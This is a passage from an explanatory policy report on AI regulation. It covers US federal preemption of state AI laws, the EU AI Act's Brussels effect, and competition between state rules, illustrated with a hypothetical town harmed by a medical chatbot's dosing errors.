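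They could also sue over the product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, a feature they blamed for a fatal crash. Section 230 did not apply because the claim was about what the company had built, not what anyone had posted.

### The moratorium that failed

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states and towns for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace them.

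The House text exempted generally applicable laws, which treat AI like anything else, but listed "civil liability" among the requirements it would block, so people disagreed about whether injury suits would survive. A critique of this kind of wording, posted on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, pointed out that the Supreme Court has read "regulating" to include common-law and product liability claims. It warned that victims would have no recourse against developers even after a death.

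Senate Republicans needed to keep the moratorium in a budget bill, which can pass with a simple majority but must be about money. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied it to federal broadband funding. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with him that exempted laws on subjects such as child safety. She then abandoned the deal, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

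Opposition to preemption was weaker than that vote suggests. Once the deal had collapsed, senators who wanted a moratorium had little reason to defend this one, and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

House Republican leaders then considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which often carries unrelated measures because Congress passes it every year. In November 2025 a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing a federal ban on state AI laws, as the law firm McGuireWoods notes in *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The defence bill passed without such a ban.

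### What the December 2025 order achieved

Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that tried to weaken state AI laws in three main ways:

- The Justice Department was to set up a task force to challenge them in court.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
- States with such laws could lose part of a $42 billion federal broadband programme and other grants.

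The order also directed the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways to preempt state rules, and called for officials to draft legislation for Congress.

The litigation has produced the most visible results, though a company sued first in both of the main cases. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and the state legislature replaced the law the following month. In August the department backed xAI again in its suit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. It filed a statement of interest, which gives the government's view without making it a party, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

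Minnesota's ban on nudification tools is an awkward target because the order called for federal legislation that would leave state child-safety laws alone, and people often use these tools on photographs of children.

A list of onerous laws does not change anyone's legal duties. Its main use is to help the task force decide which states to sue and other agencies decide which states' funding to withhold. In July 2026 the administration published a proposal against state AI laws that singled out Colorado's law, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

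The threat to cut funding is also legally weak. Congress decides how to spend federal money, and in 2018 a federal appeals court held that Trump could not withhold grants from cities over their immigration policies without Congress's approval. The threat did not stop New York's governor from signing the RAISE Act days after the order, or Illinois from adopting its audit law in July 2026. It may still have discouraged poorer states that depend more on federal grants from passing similar laws.

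### What the bills in Congress would displace

A federal law could displace state rules on how developers build models, such as testing and audit requirements, or on how businesses and the public use AI, such as a ban on unsupervised medical advice. Or it could block ordinary injury suits. Blocking those suits would hurt Alder Creek's patients most, because only a lawsuit would pay them.

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would preempt state laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). States could still regulate the use and deployment of AI. The *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section-by-Section* from Trahan's office explains that the draft also expressly preserves common-law remedies.

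The draft's wording gives injury suits further protection. It would bar states from enforcing a "law or regulation", a phrase that also appears in an older statute on boat safety. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that this phrase did not cover a common-law suit by a man whose wife was killed by a boat's propeller.

The line between building and using a model is less clear. A filter that stops a chatbot from giving doses could count as development or deployment, depending on who installs it and when, and a developer would have good reason to call it development.

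In July the sponsors turned part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and narrowed its preemption after seven weeks of comments, according to a release on Capitol Releases. The bill would require large developers to publish safety plans, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

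Section 9 of the bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026), would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of those risks, and incident reporting. It is unclear from the word "new" whether this covers California's law, which is already in force. But the office's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) identifies that law, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law as the targets. Unlike the June draft, Section 9 has no end date.

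Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act does not mention injury suits. It forbids any state "requirement" in the three areas, and the catheter suit failed because of that same word. But it also preserves generally applicable requirements that do not target AI developers, such as negligence law. A court would probably allow ordinary injury suits, though a sentence in the bill expressly allowing them would remove the doubt.

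The bill does block most suits against licensed auditors. Someone injured in an AI catastrophe could not sue an auditor that had approved the model, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The victim would need clear and convincing evidence, and would lose if the auditor had followed the rules. Without this protection, auditors might refuse the work, since a single catastrophe could bankrupt them. But the protection also removes a strong reason for them to be thorough.

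Separate Senate talks involving Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader John Thune covered a duty on developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, a government power to block unsafe models, and preemption of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The negotiators had published no text, so outsiders could not tell whether injury suits would survive. The talks had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

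The AI LEAD Act, which would let victims sue developers under federal law, would override state law only where the two conflict and would let states give stronger protection.

| Proposal | State rules on building models | State rules on using AI | Ordinary injury suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium (failed in 2025) | Blocked | Blocked | Disputed |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Blocked for three years | Kept | Kept expressly |
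| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Blocked on catastrophic-risk disclosure and audits, and on incident reports | Mostly kept | Probably kept, except most suits against licensed auditors |
| Senate talks (2026) | Blocked, to an unknown extent | Unknown | Unknown |
| AI LEAD Act | Kept unless they conflict with the Act | Kept unless they conflict with the Act | Kept, with a new federal claim |

### What would change in Alder Creek

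Either House bill would still let the patients sue for negligence. Their state's attorney general could still bring a consumer-law case like the ones eight states filed against OpenAI in October, because consumer law applies to every business.

Suppose the state's legislature responded to the deaths with a law on medical chatbots. If the law required developers to test for dosing errors while training a model, the June draft would block it for three years. The FRONTIER Act probably would not, because it defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If the law instead required clinics to check a chatbot before offering it to patients, neither bill would block it.

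The FRONTIER Act could block a state law that made developers report dangerous medical advice to state officials, even where developers had no federal duty to report it. The bill would stop states from requiring developers to report "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" to any government body, and that phrase has no minimum number of victims. The bill's federal reporting duty, however, would not cover the poisoning of forty patients. A court could avoid this gap by reading the phrase to mean only the most serious incidents, but the sponsors could fix it more reliably by using the same definition for the ban on state requirements and the federal duty.

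The state could avoid the ban by requiring the developer to warn the clinic company instead, since the ban covers only reports to government bodies. That would not have helped the Philadelphia police, who are a government body.

A similar gap exists for audits. The federal audit duty covers only developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, but the bill would also stop states from requiring catastrophic-risk audits of developers below that threshold. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it.

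In return, state attorneys general who opted in would receive audit reports and could sue developers for federal penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. But a case by the US attorney general would pause any state suit over the same violations.

### After the midterm elections

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no progress on the FRONTIER Act beyond its referral to two House committees. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. The bill will lapse in January, like the AI LEAD Act, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

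Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, so from January Congress is very unlikely to pass a moratorium without also setting federal rules. The 2025 attempt relied on a Republican majority passing a budget bill without Democratic votes. Until the new Congress meets, Republicans could still try to add preemption to a year-end bill.

Democrats have also proposed laws to help victims. In October a House Democrat published a draft bill that would make it easier to sue AI developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a plan on catastrophic risks the same day (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

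But Trump can veto any of these bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. In September, Attorney General Todd Blanche opposed new AI laws, arguing that existing ones are enough (Charles, 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*). Any law that passes will therefore probably be a trade in which developers accept federal duties and states give up some of their own rules. The important question for places like Alder Creek is whether the trade includes injury suits.

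### The case for one national rule

In an article quoted by DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan argue that the most advanced AI systems are "built in one state and used in all 50". One state's training rules can therefore shape the model that people in the other 49 use. If two states require incompatible training methods, the developer has to leave one of those states.

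The federal government also has expertise that states lack. To test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, officials need people who know how such weapons work, and most of that knowledge is classified. Few states could hire enough of these specialists, and fifty separate teams would mostly repeat one another's work.

Complying with many rulebooks also costs money. If a start-up spent $20,000 on legal advice for each of the 50 states, it would spend $1 million. This argument is strong for small companies but weak for OpenAI or Google. New York's law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the companies that complain most about state safety laws can usually afford to obey them.

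All of these arguments are about rules for building models, and they do little to justify blocking injury suits. Carmakers also sell one design nationwide, and they have faced different negligence law in each state for a century. Developers can reply that a large verdict has much the same effect as a regulation, because a company that loses in one state will change its product everywhere. That is sometimes true, but a verdict also compensates the injured person, which a regulation usually does not.

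### When nothing replaces the state's remedy

A federal law can remove a patient's state claim without providing a useful replacement. Juan Davila, a Texan with arthritis, blamed severe internal bleeding on his health plan, which had refused to cover the drug his doctor prescribed until he tried a cheaper one. In *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a federal statute on employee benefits displaced his claim under Texas law. That statute would let him recover little more than the cost of the prescribed drug.

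Federal regulators may also do less than the states they displace. In 2004 the federal regulator of national banks exempted those banks from state laws against abusive home loans and applied much weaker standards instead. In 2010, after the mortgage crisis, Congress limited the regulator's power to override state laws.

The same could happen with AI, since a later administration may not enforce rules that an earlier one negotiated. In November 2026, the Justice Department created a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases on AI misuse (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). But officials in Washington have many cases larger than Alder Creek's to choose from.

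Congress can preempt state claims and still compensate victims. In 1986 it barred most suits over the design of childhood vaccines but created a fund to compensate injured children. It could instead set a federal minimum and let states go further, as the AI LEAD Act would.

State officials do not generally object to federal rules. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI development immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). States have a much stronger case for keeping the lawsuits that compensate their injured residents than for keeping fifty separate sets of AI tests for biological weapons risks.

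### Limits on EU countries

According to its preamble, the EU's AI Act also stops member countries from restricting the development, sale or use of AI systems it covers unless it allows them to. It lets them adopt stricter limits on remote facial recognition and stronger protection for workers. They can also legislate on matters it does not cover, as Italy did in 2025 when it made spreading harmful deepfakes a crime. Under the new Product Liability Directive, countries may not make their rules on defective products harsher or milder than the EU's. But both laws leave ordinary national claims for negligence in place. If Alder Creek were in Austria, its legislature would have less freedom to regulate AI developers than an American state has today, but its patients would have both an EU-wide claim for a defective product and an Austrian claim for negligence.

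## Do strict local rules change what developers do elsewhere?

Alder Creek's residents might get a safer chatbot even if neither Congress nor their state passed an AI law. If EU rules made the developer check the chatbot's answers about drug doses, the company might run the same check everywhere instead of building a separate version for Europe. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this pattern the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and developed the idea in a 2020 book.

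An American developer that must follow EU rules for its Austrian customers shows the Brussels effect if it also follows them for its customers in Texas. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* attributes the effect to the appeal of a market of 450 million consumers, not to coercion. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, warns that people use the term loosely, including for laws such as the GDPR that bind some foreign companies directly.

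### Bradford's five conditions

In Bradford's account, companies tend to apply one place's rules worldwide when five conditions hold:

- The place has a market so large that companies would rather comply than leave.
- Its regulators have the expertise to write detailed rules and the power to punish violations.
- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere, so a company that meets them can usually sell its product anywhere.
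- The businesses it regulates cannot easily escape by moving. An investor can take money to another country, but a company that wants Austrian customers has to sell to people in Austria.
- Making separate versions for different places would cost more than making one.

Scholars call it a de facto Brussels effect when companies choose to follow EU rules outside the EU, and a de jure effect when other governments copy those rules into law. The first can lead to the second, because a company that already follows EU rules everywhere has a reason to ask its own government to impose them on cheaper local competitors.

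### One version or two

Suppose the developer adds a dosing safeguard to its chatbot for the EU (the figures here are invented). Applying it worldwide would cost an extra $3 million a year because checking each answer takes more computing, while keeping a separate EU version would cost $5 million. The company would save $2 million a year by using the safeguard everywhere, and Alder Creek's residents would get it too. But if engineers could turn the safeguard on by location for $0.5 million a year, the company would save $2.5 million by leaving it off outside the EU, including in Alder Creek.

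Customers can change the company's decision. If the safeguard made the chatbot slower and cost the company $4 million a year in lost profit outside Europe, using it everywhere would cost $7 million, and the company would keep two versions. If American hospitals paid an extra $3 million a year for a chatbot that met EU standards, the company would use the safeguard everywhere, even if turning it off outside Europe were cheap.

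Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) argue in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that whether a local rule changes a company's products elsewhere depends largely on how early in development the company would have to split its product. Collecting different data or training a second model costs far more than changing what appears on the screen. When Europe tightened its rules on driver assistance, Tesla limited its Autopilot system there with a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

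The same reasoning suggests which AI duties will spread:

| Duty | How a company could limit it to the EU | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Better training data or methods | Train a second model | Spreads |
| Safety tests of a model | Release a separate European model | Spreads |
| Technical documents | Share them only with European regulators and customers | Spreads if the documents are public |
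| Human reviewers | Hire them only for European users | Mostly stays local, because the cost grows with the number of users |
| Notices that a user is talking to AI | Change the screen by location | Stays local, unless customers elsewhere expect a notice |
| Age checks | Check only users in the EU | Stays local |
| Blocked features | Turn them off by location | Stays local |

Training rules would spread less if the EU required developers to use European data, because they would need a second model anyway. Rules on how a company manages risk may spread easily, since most of the cost comes from setting up the system. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a study for the European Commission, which estimated that a quality management system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain.

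Safety tests could help Alder Creek's patients even if the developer did not fix the problem. If a test for European regulators revealed dosing errors, the developer would know that the same model was dangerous in America. The patients' lawyers could ask for the results in discovery, and they would be strong evidence of carelessness if the company had kept selling the model unchanged. But Siegmann and Anderljung point out that this risk could lead some companies to create separate products and risk teams for Europe.

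### What the GDPR changed outside Europe

The GDPR is the usual example of the Brussels effect in technology. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) names Apple and Google among the companies that adopted the GDPR's standards worldwide, and notes that the law inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil. Microsoft announced in May 2018 that it would extend the law's main rights to consumers everywhere.

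Shortly before the GDPR took effect, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish company to contracts with its American one, so the GDPR would not cover them. They got some of the same privacy settings as users in Europe, but could not enforce them under the GDPR.

The economist Christian Peukert and colleagues measured how the GDPR affected more than 110,000 websites, from a year before it took effect until six months after. Websites, including those the GDPR did not bind, cut back their connections to outside technology firms, many of which collect data on visitors. This is good evidence that the law changed behaviour beyond its legal reach. But they also found that Google lost less business than its smaller rivals and gained market share, so the change was not purely a gain for consumers.

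AI companies still write their privacy policies in the GDPR's vocabulary, according to *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025). The policies showed few signs of the AI Act's influence. Only Mistral, a French developer, referred to the Act explicitly, and it did so in a supplementary document. These findings are weak evidence of how much either law affects what developers do, because companies would be unlikely to describe safety tests in a privacy policy and can borrow the GDPR's wording without changing how they handle data.

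### The 2022 forecast

Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that parts of the AI Act would change products outside Europe. They thought this was especially likely for AI in medical devices, because manufacturers usually make one device for the whole world. They expected less effect on credit scoring and government uses of AI, where companies already adapt their products to each country.

Nobody can yet test the main prediction, because the EU has postponed its strict rules for high-risk AI systems. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a law delaying them came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

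The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments, which made compliance harder than expected. Siegmann and Anderljung had rated the EU's ability to write and enforce rules highly, but doubted that the AI Act's national regulators would have enough staff. Politics probably mattered too. Crum wrote in 2025 that pressure from the Trump administration, European companies and European politicians had led the Commission to consider a pause.

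The delay weakens two of Bradford's conditions by casting doubt on the EU's regulatory capacity and giving other places time to adopt stricter rules. Companies that had already paid to prepare might still keep their new procedures, but they have less reason to extend them to customers elsewhere before the EU makes those procedures mandatory.

The EU kept its rules on general-purpose models in force, and the same law added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban starts in December 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). It also covers a general image tool if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images with it and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

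Siegmann and Anderljung expected most bans to have little direct effect abroad, because a company can withhold the banned product from Europe. X's response to the Grok scandal partly fits that expectation, because X promised to block the generation of such images only in places where they are illegal.

The EU also requires companies to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated pictures, sound, video and text, and developers may be more likely to follow this rule elsewhere. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. A picture made in Texas can appear on a screen in Vienna within minutes, so a developer might find it simpler to mark everything.

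### Products held back from Europe

Sometimes a company keeps a product out of Europe instead of changing it for everyone. Google opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator had raised concerns. Apple delayed its AI features on European iPhones until spring 2025, about five months after their American launch, and blamed the EU's competition rules for large technology companies. Meta's assistant reached the EU in March 2025, a year and a half after its American launch, and at first handled only text.

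In these cases, European rules or regulators affected when Europeans got a product, and sometimes what it could do, but there is little sign that they changed it for anyone else. The companies all eventually released their products in Europe, which supports Bradford's claim that the market is too large to abandon. But they could release a product later in one region than in another, so they did not need to follow EU rules everywhere. The companies blamed the delays on privacy or competition law, so the delays are little evidence of the AI Act's effects. Companies also have a reason to exaggerate the burden of regulation, since a delayed product puts pressure on legislators.

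Since 2024, Meta's licences for its downloadable Llama models that can process images have excluded people and companies based in the EU. The exclusion does not apply to people who use a finished product containing one of these models. A clinic in Vienna therefore has no licence to build a chatbot on one, but its patients can use a chatbot that an American company built on the same model.

### Who signed the EU's code

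The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a better test because it concerns the models themselves. It covers transparency, copyright and, for the most powerful models, safety. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognized way to show that it obeys the AI Act.

When the Commission published its first list in August 2025, 26 companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list.

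Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have to assess a powerful model's most serious risks before releasing it in Europe. If they sell the same model in America, Americans benefit from the assessment too. But it is hard to know how much the code changed what developers do, because sixteen companies had already promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and some American states now have similar requirements.

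The code would also do little for Alder Creek. The main risks developers assess under it are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model and large-scale manipulation. A developer could follow all of it and still release a chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a heart drug.

### Is the AI Act worth copying?

Crum doubts that the AI Act will repeat the GDPR's success. Privacy law already had settled principles when the EU wrote the GDPR, but nobody is sure what the main risks of AI will be. The Act therefore relies heavily on procedures and leaves many details for later, which gives other governments less to copy. Crum expects regulators, including the EU, to try different approaches and borrow from one another. At a Paris summit in February 2025, the EU's members and China backed a joint statement on AI that the United States and Britain declined to sign.

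The legal scholars Marco Almada and Anca Radu worry instead that the Act might spread and do harm. The EU modelled it on product safety law, which it also uses for toys and machinery. In *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, Almada (2025) acknowledges that this choice has advantages, since product safety regulators have decades of experience and other countries have already copied the EU's system. But Almada and Radu argued in 2024 that such rules protect fundamental rights poorly. As Crum summarizes their argument, a worldwide AI Act would spread that weakness and might even help undermine those rights.

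Their objection is persuasive for AI that governments use on their own people. Software that selects welfare claimants for investigation could be accurate and well documented and still treat them unjustly. The objection matters less in Alder Creek, where the harm is a physical injury from a faulty product, the kind of harm product safety law is meant to address.

Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, object to Bradford's view that companies validate the EU's rules by following them. They argue that companies comply because refusing is expensive. Meta earns about a quarter of its revenue in Europe and received a €1.2 billion privacy fine there in 2023. Complying under that pressure does not show that the people affected have consented to the rules, least of all people outside Europe. But the objection is about who has the right to make rules,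 so a patient could still benefit from a safeguard that the company adopted unwillingly.

### Countries that receive the rules

Guatemala has little influence over EU rules. The EU's economy is more than 100 times as large as Guatemala's, so a Guatemalan company that wants to sell AI in the EU has to accept its terms and pay for any required checks. The company might then lobby its own government for the same rules, so that local competitors faced the same costs. If it succeeded, Guatemalans would live under laws written for a much richer region by officials they did not elect. Guatemala was one of about 20 Latin American and Caribbean countries that signed the Santiago Declaration on AI in 2023, but the declaration sets out principles and does not give them a vote on EU rules.

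The AI Act can affect African companies even when it does not bind them. Okoro and Radeljić studied South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt, and found that the pressure often comes through contracts. For example, a European bank that buys fraud detection software from a company in Lagos may demand test results, audit rights and prompt notice of faults, partly because of its own duties under other EU laws. The supplier may have to agree or lose the customer, even if the AI Act does not require these terms.

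The AI Act normally does not cover an African bank that buys software from a European company and uses it only at home. The bank may still benefit slightly from the Brussels effect by receiving better documents and instructions, because the supplier has to prepare them for European customers.

Okoro and Radeljić worked from laws, policy documents and imagined business scenarios, so their study shows how the pressure could arise but not how many companies face it. They recommend that the EU's AI Office publish guidance for companies outside Europe and that customers ask less of small suppliers. Business associations could also write shared questionnaires and contract terms, so that a start-up in Nairobi would not have to answer each European customer from scratch.

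The African Union's 2024 AI strategy shares some language with the EU's AI Act but sorts risks differently, according to Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*. The strategy has separate categories for environmental harm and for threats to African values, including the loss of indigenous knowledge. Mining and oil spills have damaged parts of the continent, which helps explain why the strategy gives so much weight to electronic waste and to data centres that use scarce water. However, it is not binding, and a company that only wants to satisfy European regulators has no reason to take it into account.

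Rules designed for Europe can also miss dangers elsewhere. A developer could test a model's medical answers thoroughly in German and French and learn little about its errors in Hausa, which tens of millions of people in West Africa speak, or in K'iche', a Mayan language of Guatemala. Patients who speak these languages would use the same model as Austrians without the same protection.

### Safer products without a right to sue

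When a developer voluntarily applies EU rules worldwide, people elsewhere may be less likely to be harmed, but they do not gain a right to compensation. An Austrian injured by a defective chatbot can seek compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, but a resident of Alder Creek who received the same wrong answer normally cannot. The developer can also withdraw a voluntary safeguard at any time.

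Even the effect of liability law on product safety is uncertain. Siegmann and Anderljung found no evidence on whether the EU's 1985 product liability directive had made products safer outside the EU. Companies rarely say when they have changed a design to avoid lawsuits, and some may buy insurance or raise prices instead.

EU rules can still help foreign victims indirectly. If the developer had run a dosing check for Austrians and switched it off for Americans, Alder Creek's patients could argue that a safer design was available and affordable. American judges sometimes keep foreign regulations out of a trial because jurors might mistake them for American law, but patients can more easily use the company's own European product as evidence. If the developer had falsely advertised that it followed EU safety standards everywhere, the state's attorney general could sue it for deception.

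People outside Europe gain a right to sue only if their own legislators create one. Australia's parliament did this in 1992 by adopting strict liability rules for defective products, modelled on the EU's 1985 directive. Injured Australians could then sue under those rules in their own courts.

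## Does a patchwork of rules weaken protection or produce useful experiments?

Suppose Alder Creek's state makes developers test their chatbots for dosing errors and the state next door does not. There are two theories about what would happen, both much older than AI. Pessimists expect developers to favour the laxer state until the stricter one relaxes its rule. Optimists expect other states to watch the results and copy the rule if it works.

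### Company charters and ice

The pessimists' theory comes from company law. An American company can incorporate in any state, regardless of where it does business, and courts generally use the law of the state where it is incorporated to settle disputes between its managers and shareholders. In 1974 William Cary, a law professor who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in the *Yale Law Journal* that states competed for incorporation fees by giving managers more freedom. He thought Delaware was leading this "race for the bottom", and he wanted Congress to set minimum standards.

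Other scholars replied that investors pay less for shares in badly governed companies, which gives managers a reason to choose a state with good law. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Charter Competition* (2017) rejects both views but is closer to Cary's. It argues that competition among states can only produce deregulation, because voters cannot impose meaningful rules on companies without first ending the competition.

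Credit card regulation followed Cary's pattern. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that a national bank could charge customers in other states the interest rate its home state allowed. South Dakota removed its limit on interest rates, and Citibank moved its credit card business there from New York. Delaware then loosened its own rules. Other states could keep their limits, but these no longer protected residents who borrowed from a bank in South Dakota.

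The theory that a patchwork of rules produces useful experiments comes from a 1932 Supreme Court case. Oklahoma required a licence to make ice for sale, and officials could refuse one where existing plants met the need. The Court struck down the law. In dissent, Justice Louis Brandeis admitted that nobody knew whether limiting new plants was sound, but argued that states should be free to find out. He wrote that a single state could "serve as a laboratory" without risk to the rest of the country. Cai and Treisman (2007) recount in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* that the argument has since been used at the Supreme Court to defend state choices on everything from medical marijuana to gun-free school zones.

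Brandeis also recognized that differing state rules could weaken protection. A year later, he described the states' competition for companies as a race "not of diligence but of laxity".

Ice suited a state experiment because a plant sells mostly to people nearby, so a bad law would hurt mainly Oklahoma. But an AI developer can serve every state from the same servers, so a bad law in one state can affect people in the others.

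### Two states and a safeguard

Which theory fits depends largely on what makes a rule apply to a company. Suppose two states, East and West, each host one AI developer, and both developers serve people in both states. Hosting a developer brings a state jobs and taxes worth 4. If the developers work without a certain safeguard, the resulting harm costs each state 3.

Suppose each state's rule applies only to developers based there. If one state drops its rule, both developers move there and stop using the safeguard. The table lists East's result first and West's second.

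| | West keeps its rule | West drops its rule |
|---|---|---|
| East keeps its rule | 4, 4 | −3, 5 |
| East drops its rule | 5, −3 | 1, 1 |

East does better by dropping its rule whatever West does, since 5 is more than 4 and 1 is more than −3. The same is true for West. Both therefore drop their rules and get 1 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had kept them.

Now suppose each state's rule binds any developer that serves its residents, so a developer gains nothing by moving. If East drops its rule, the developers might keep the safeguard everywhere, which leaves East with 4, or switch it off for East's residents, which leaves East with 1. East cannot do better than 4, so it has no reason to drop the rule.

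A small state may still have to drop its rule. If the safeguard would cost a developer 2 in West and its customers there bring in only 1, the developer will leave. West would then drop the rule if its residents valued the chatbot at more than the 3 they lose through harm. But if East has already made the developer build the safeguard, using it in West might cost almost nothing, so a small state has a good reason to copy a large state's rule closely.

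Cars are the best-known example of a race towards stricter rules, which the political scientist David Vogel called the "California effect" in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. California's emission standards apply to all new cars sold there, so a carmaker can't avoid them by moving its factory. Federal law lets other states adopt California's standards in place of the federal ones, but not write their own. In a study of 129 countries, *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards* (2013), Saikawa found a similar race to the top, which she attributed to pressure from countries that import cars.

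The effect is weaker for pollution in general. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, examined spending on pollution control from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role" for California. That result fits the example of the two states, because much of this spending is on factories, and a state can regulate only those inside its borders.

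### Three laws for the largest developers

A developer could not avoid New York's RAISE Act by moving its headquarters, because the act also covers models released or operating in New York. Illinois's registration duty has a similar scope. Neither state should therefore have to weaken its law to keep developers from leaving.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover the same companies. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put their main duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. The table compares the laws' other provisions, using the text of AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education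 (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois penalties and first summary date come from an earlier version of the bill.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
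| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | Not in the act | Yes |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| First public summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

The laws have converged. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three states use "the same core regulatory template", and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the states have in effect created a national standard.

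New York weakened its bill before it became law. The version its legislature passed in 2025 required annual independent audits and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version follows California's law closely. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says the audit requirement disappeared after negotiations with "heavy industry influence". Lobbying explains the changes better than a race to the bottom, since a developer could not have escaped either version by moving.

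Illinois then required the audits that New York had given up. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out that auditors must check whether a company's safety procedures work in practice, while California and New York rely on the company's own account. Audits could therefore reveal a false safety claim, though only for catastrophic risks.

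For patients in Alder Creek, the three laws' similarities matter more than their differences. None lets an injured person sue over a violation, though all three leave existing rights to sue in place. The penalties are also small, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer large enough to be penalized.

California and Illinois have also limited experiments by their own local governments. California blocks city and county rules adopted since January 2025 on how developers of the most powerful models manage catastrophic risks. Illinois lets only the state regulate these models.

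### Colorado's law that never started

Colorado passed a more ambitious law, its AI Act, in May 2024. The act covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or medical care. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, and required deployers to assess the effects of their systems every year.

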